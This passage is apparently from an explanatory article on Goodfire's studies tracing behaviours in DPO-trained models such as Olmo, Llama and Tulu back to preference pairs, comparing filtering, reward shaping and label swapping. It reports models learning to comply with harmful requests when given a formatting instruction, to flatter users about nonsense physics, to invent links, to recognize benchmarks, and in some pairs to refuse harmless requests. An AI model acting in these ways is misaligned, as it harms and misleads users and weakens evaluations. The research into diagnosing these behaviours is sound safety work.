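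The 90% figure is impressive but narrow. The test prompts came from Dolci, so the figure doesn't show how well the method predicts behavior on unfamiliar prompts. It also measures changes in the autoencoder's own features, which only indirectly reflect behavior that a user would notice. The safety tests are better evidence, because the method flagged compliance with unsafe requests and separate benchmarks confirmed the problem.

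Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the results. It is building the method into Silico, a research tool it sells for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. But the data are public, so others can check the work. Ai2 (2026) says this openness made the tracing possible, because Goodfire could change one part of the training and compare the result with Ai2's official models.

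### Dropping 5% of the pairs

Once they knew that refusals were the problem, the researchers used a simpler measure than the autoencoder. They subtracted a model's average activations on harmless prompts from its average activations on harmful prompts to get a "refusal direction". To give an answer a refusal score, they measured how far each token's activations pointed in this direction and took the highest value. The filter dropped the pairs in which the rejected answer's score exceeded the chosen answer's by the most.

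They also tried changing the loss, which they call reward shaping. With $s_w$ and $s_l$ as the standardized refusal scores of the chosen and rejected answers, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(m + \lambda(s_w - s_l)\big),$$

where $\lambda$ is negative. If $\lambda$ is −2 and the rejected answer's refusal score is 1.5 higher, the added term is +3, which lowers the pair's weight at the start of training from 0.5 to 0.05. If the chosen answer's score is 1.5 higher, the weight rises to 0.95. The DFPO loss of Zhang and colleagues works in the same way, so reward shaping amounts to adding refusal as one more aspect.

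Each cell in the table gives the rate of harmful responses, the share of harmless requests answered and the average accuracy, all in percent. The 70-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, used an older Ai2 collection of 337,000 pairs instead of Dolci.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Olmo 3.1 32B | Tulu 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 15.7 / 88.8 / 40.4 | 12.0 / 89.6 / 54.1 | 9.0 / 90.0 / 58.8 | 7.4 / 88.4 / 50.7 |
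| DPO, all pairs | 21.7 / 98.8 / 43.4 | 13.2 / 98.0 / 62.9 | 14.3 / 100 / 69.8 | 19.7 / 97.6 / 62.3 |
| DPO, 5% of pairs dropped | 15.6 / 96.0 / 42.9 | 5.8 / 93.2 / 63.3 | 5.1 / 97.6 / 68.8 | 5.0 / 94.0 / 62.2 |
| DPO, reward shaping | 4.0 / 84.4 / 42.5 | 1.4 / 80.4 / 64.0 | 3.4 / 96.4 / 68.9 | 0.3 / 85.6 / 63.1 |

Dropping 5% of the pairs, about 13,000 in Dolci, reduced harmful responses to their pre-DPO level or lower in all four models. The models kept most of their accuracy gain and still answered more harmless requests than before DPO.

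Bhalla and colleagues prefer reward shaping, which reduced harmful responses the most. But three of the four models trained with it answered fewer harmless requests than they had before DPO, possibly because the loss rewards refusal whatever the prompt. The filter looks like the better choice for a developer who wants to keep the models useful.

The comparison doesn't include a run with a random 5% of pairs removed, though removing so few at random probably wouldn't reduce harmful responses this much. For the two smaller models, the researchers report the best of several settings. They tried only one filter setting on each of the larger models, and it worked there too. *Concept Influence* reports a similar result on other data. Training on only the 5% of examples that scored as safest produced the same level of ability as training on the full dataset, with less harmful behavior.

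### Flattery about physics

The version that starts from prompts found stranger lessons. In one group of pairs, users ask confused or pseudo-profound questions about physics, and the chosen answers flatter them. One tells a user puzzled by the double-slit experiment that their confusion is a sign of deep thinking, while the rejected answer goes almost straight to the physics.

The researchers tested this with 100 physics prompts padded with fake formulas and nonsense equations. The answers' average praise for the user's question rose from 1.32 before DPO to 2.18 after it, on a seven-point scale. Scores on general tests of sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, barely changed, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

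The table shows this behavior and three others that the method found. Lower is better in every row.

| Behavior | Before DPO | DPO, all pairs | Suspect pairs removed | Strongest reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for nonsense physics (1–7) | 1.32 | 2.18 | – | 1.80 |
| Invented links in answers to 100 prompts | 37 | 412 | 354 | 399 |
| Recognizing a benchmark from its description | 8% | 25% | 28% | 23% |
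| Features of an odd genre of fan fiction (average score) | 3.26 | 3.87 | 3.83–3.91 | – |

In the fan fiction, characters relax in a pond and pass gas, which kills the fish. The chosen response in these pairs contains the scene, and the rejected one is a polite refusal. Probably no one would have thought to write a test for this in advance.

Finding these behaviors was easier than removing them. The filter removed all 9,732 pairs it found with links in the chosen answer, but this undid only about 15% of the increase in invented links. That was the only statistically significant reduction in any of the behaviors. Bhalla and colleagues think the model learns the same habits indirectly from related pairs. They also found many more examples of the fan fiction in Olmo's supervised fine-tuning data, so DPO may have amplified something the model had already learned.

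Filtering may also fail outside preference data. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* tested several ways of flagging examples, including variants of Goodfire's, on 25,000 of Olmo's supervised fine-tuning examples, and found filtering much less effective than expected. A developer has to retrain the model to find out whether removing the obvious examples removes the behavior.

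### Tracing a behavior back from the trained model

An earlier Goodfire study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), instead started from a behavior that a trained model already had. Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri examined OLMo 2 7B, which refused certain harmful requests before DPO but complied afterward if the request included a formatting instruction. The model refused every time they asked for a message spreading false information about a competitor, but complied 95% of the time when they added "no more than 50 words".

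For each of 150 such prompts, the researchers took the average activations for the answer from after DPO and subtracted those for the answer from before it. The average of these differences is the probe, $p$, a direction that represents the change in behavior. They then scored every training pair by

$$\text{score} = \cos\big(p,\; a(y_w) - a(y_l)\big),$$

where $a(y)$ is the average activation for an answer. The cosine is close to 1 when the step from the rejected to the chosen answer points in the same direction as the change in behavior. The highest-scoring pairs were mostly crude or harmful requests in which the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused.

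Removing the 30,000 pairs that the probe scored highest, about 8% of the dataset, and retraining reduced the harmful behavior by 63%. This was a larger reduction than with rankings by GPT-5 mini or a gradient-based influence method, although both did better than the probe when the researchers removed far fewer pairs.

Scoring the dataset cost about $30 with the probe, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for GPT-5 mini. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. To find the 150 prompts, the researchers had both versions of the model answer each of 8,000 candidates 100 times with the formatting instruction and 100 times without it. GPT-5 mini then scored all 3.2 million answers.

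The largest reduction, 84%, came from choosing four of the 20 models that wrote the dataset's answers and dropping every pair that contained an answer from any of them. This filter is much blunter, and would remove about 37% of the pairs if all 20 models had contributed equally. Four ways of ranking the models each picked a different set of four to drop, and 84% is the best of the four results.

### Were the labels wrong?

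Xiao and Aranguri reduced the harmful behavior by 78% when they swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 30,000 pairs, compared with 63% when they removed the pairs. They take this as a sign of systematic mislabeling. If so, the pairs contain useful information about when to refuse, and removing them loses that information. In contrast, Gao and colleagues found that correcting suspicious labels in UltraFeedback helped much less than dropping difficult pairs.

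But swapping the labels should reduce compliance more than removing the pairs, even if the original labels were defensible, because removal only takes away training toward compliance while swapping adds training toward refusal. The extra 15 points therefore show how the pairs affect the model's behavior. Whether the labels are wrong depends on the standard for judging the answers. GPT-4o graded them with a rubric, and a vivid comic story may deserve a higher grade for following instructions than a refusal does.

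Side effects are a better test of whether the labels were wrong, because correcting wrong labels shouldn't harm anything else. Swapping the labels slightly lowered the score on school mathematics, while removing the pairs did not, so some of the original labels were probably right. Both changes also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

The pairs at the opposite end of the ranking give stronger evidence of bad labeling. In one, the chosen answer refuses to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television show. The same dataset rewards explicit stories about television characters, and no sensible policy would produce both labels. Swapping only the pairs that favor compliance makes the model more cautious but leaves the needless refusals in place. A developer would do better to decide on a policy and relabel both kinds of pairs.

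### Discovered labels and fixed aspects

An aspect label is a judgment about which answer is better in some respect, such as honesty. An activation feature describes what an answer contains, such as links or praise, and someone still has to decide whether that is good. For example, links are useful when they work, but the features that detect them don't show whether the pages exist.

Features have the advantage that nobody has to choose the aspects in advance. Preference divergence could select the wrong pairs if it used UltraFeedback's four aspects, for example, because a competent answer to a dangerous request may match or beat a refusal on all four. Selecting pairs with a reward model that undervalues refusals would have the same problem.

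Discovered labels can overlap as much as ratings do. When Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop the Llama model from learning to overuse one kind of formatting, such as bold text, its use of other kinds, such as tables and emoji, usually fell too. Labels from single autoencoder features separated the styles better but reduced the targeted style less, perhaps because each feature covers only some uses of that style.

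The two approaches work best in sequence. In the safety experiments, the researchers used the autoencoder to find that the pairs were weakening refusals, then defined refusal as an aspect and scored every pair on it. That one additional label, computed without annotators, undid most of the damage. This worked because refusals are easy to recognize and the harmful pairs were concentrated in a small part of the dataset. Flattery about physics is just as easy to describe, but training on a score for it undid less than half of the increase in such flattery.
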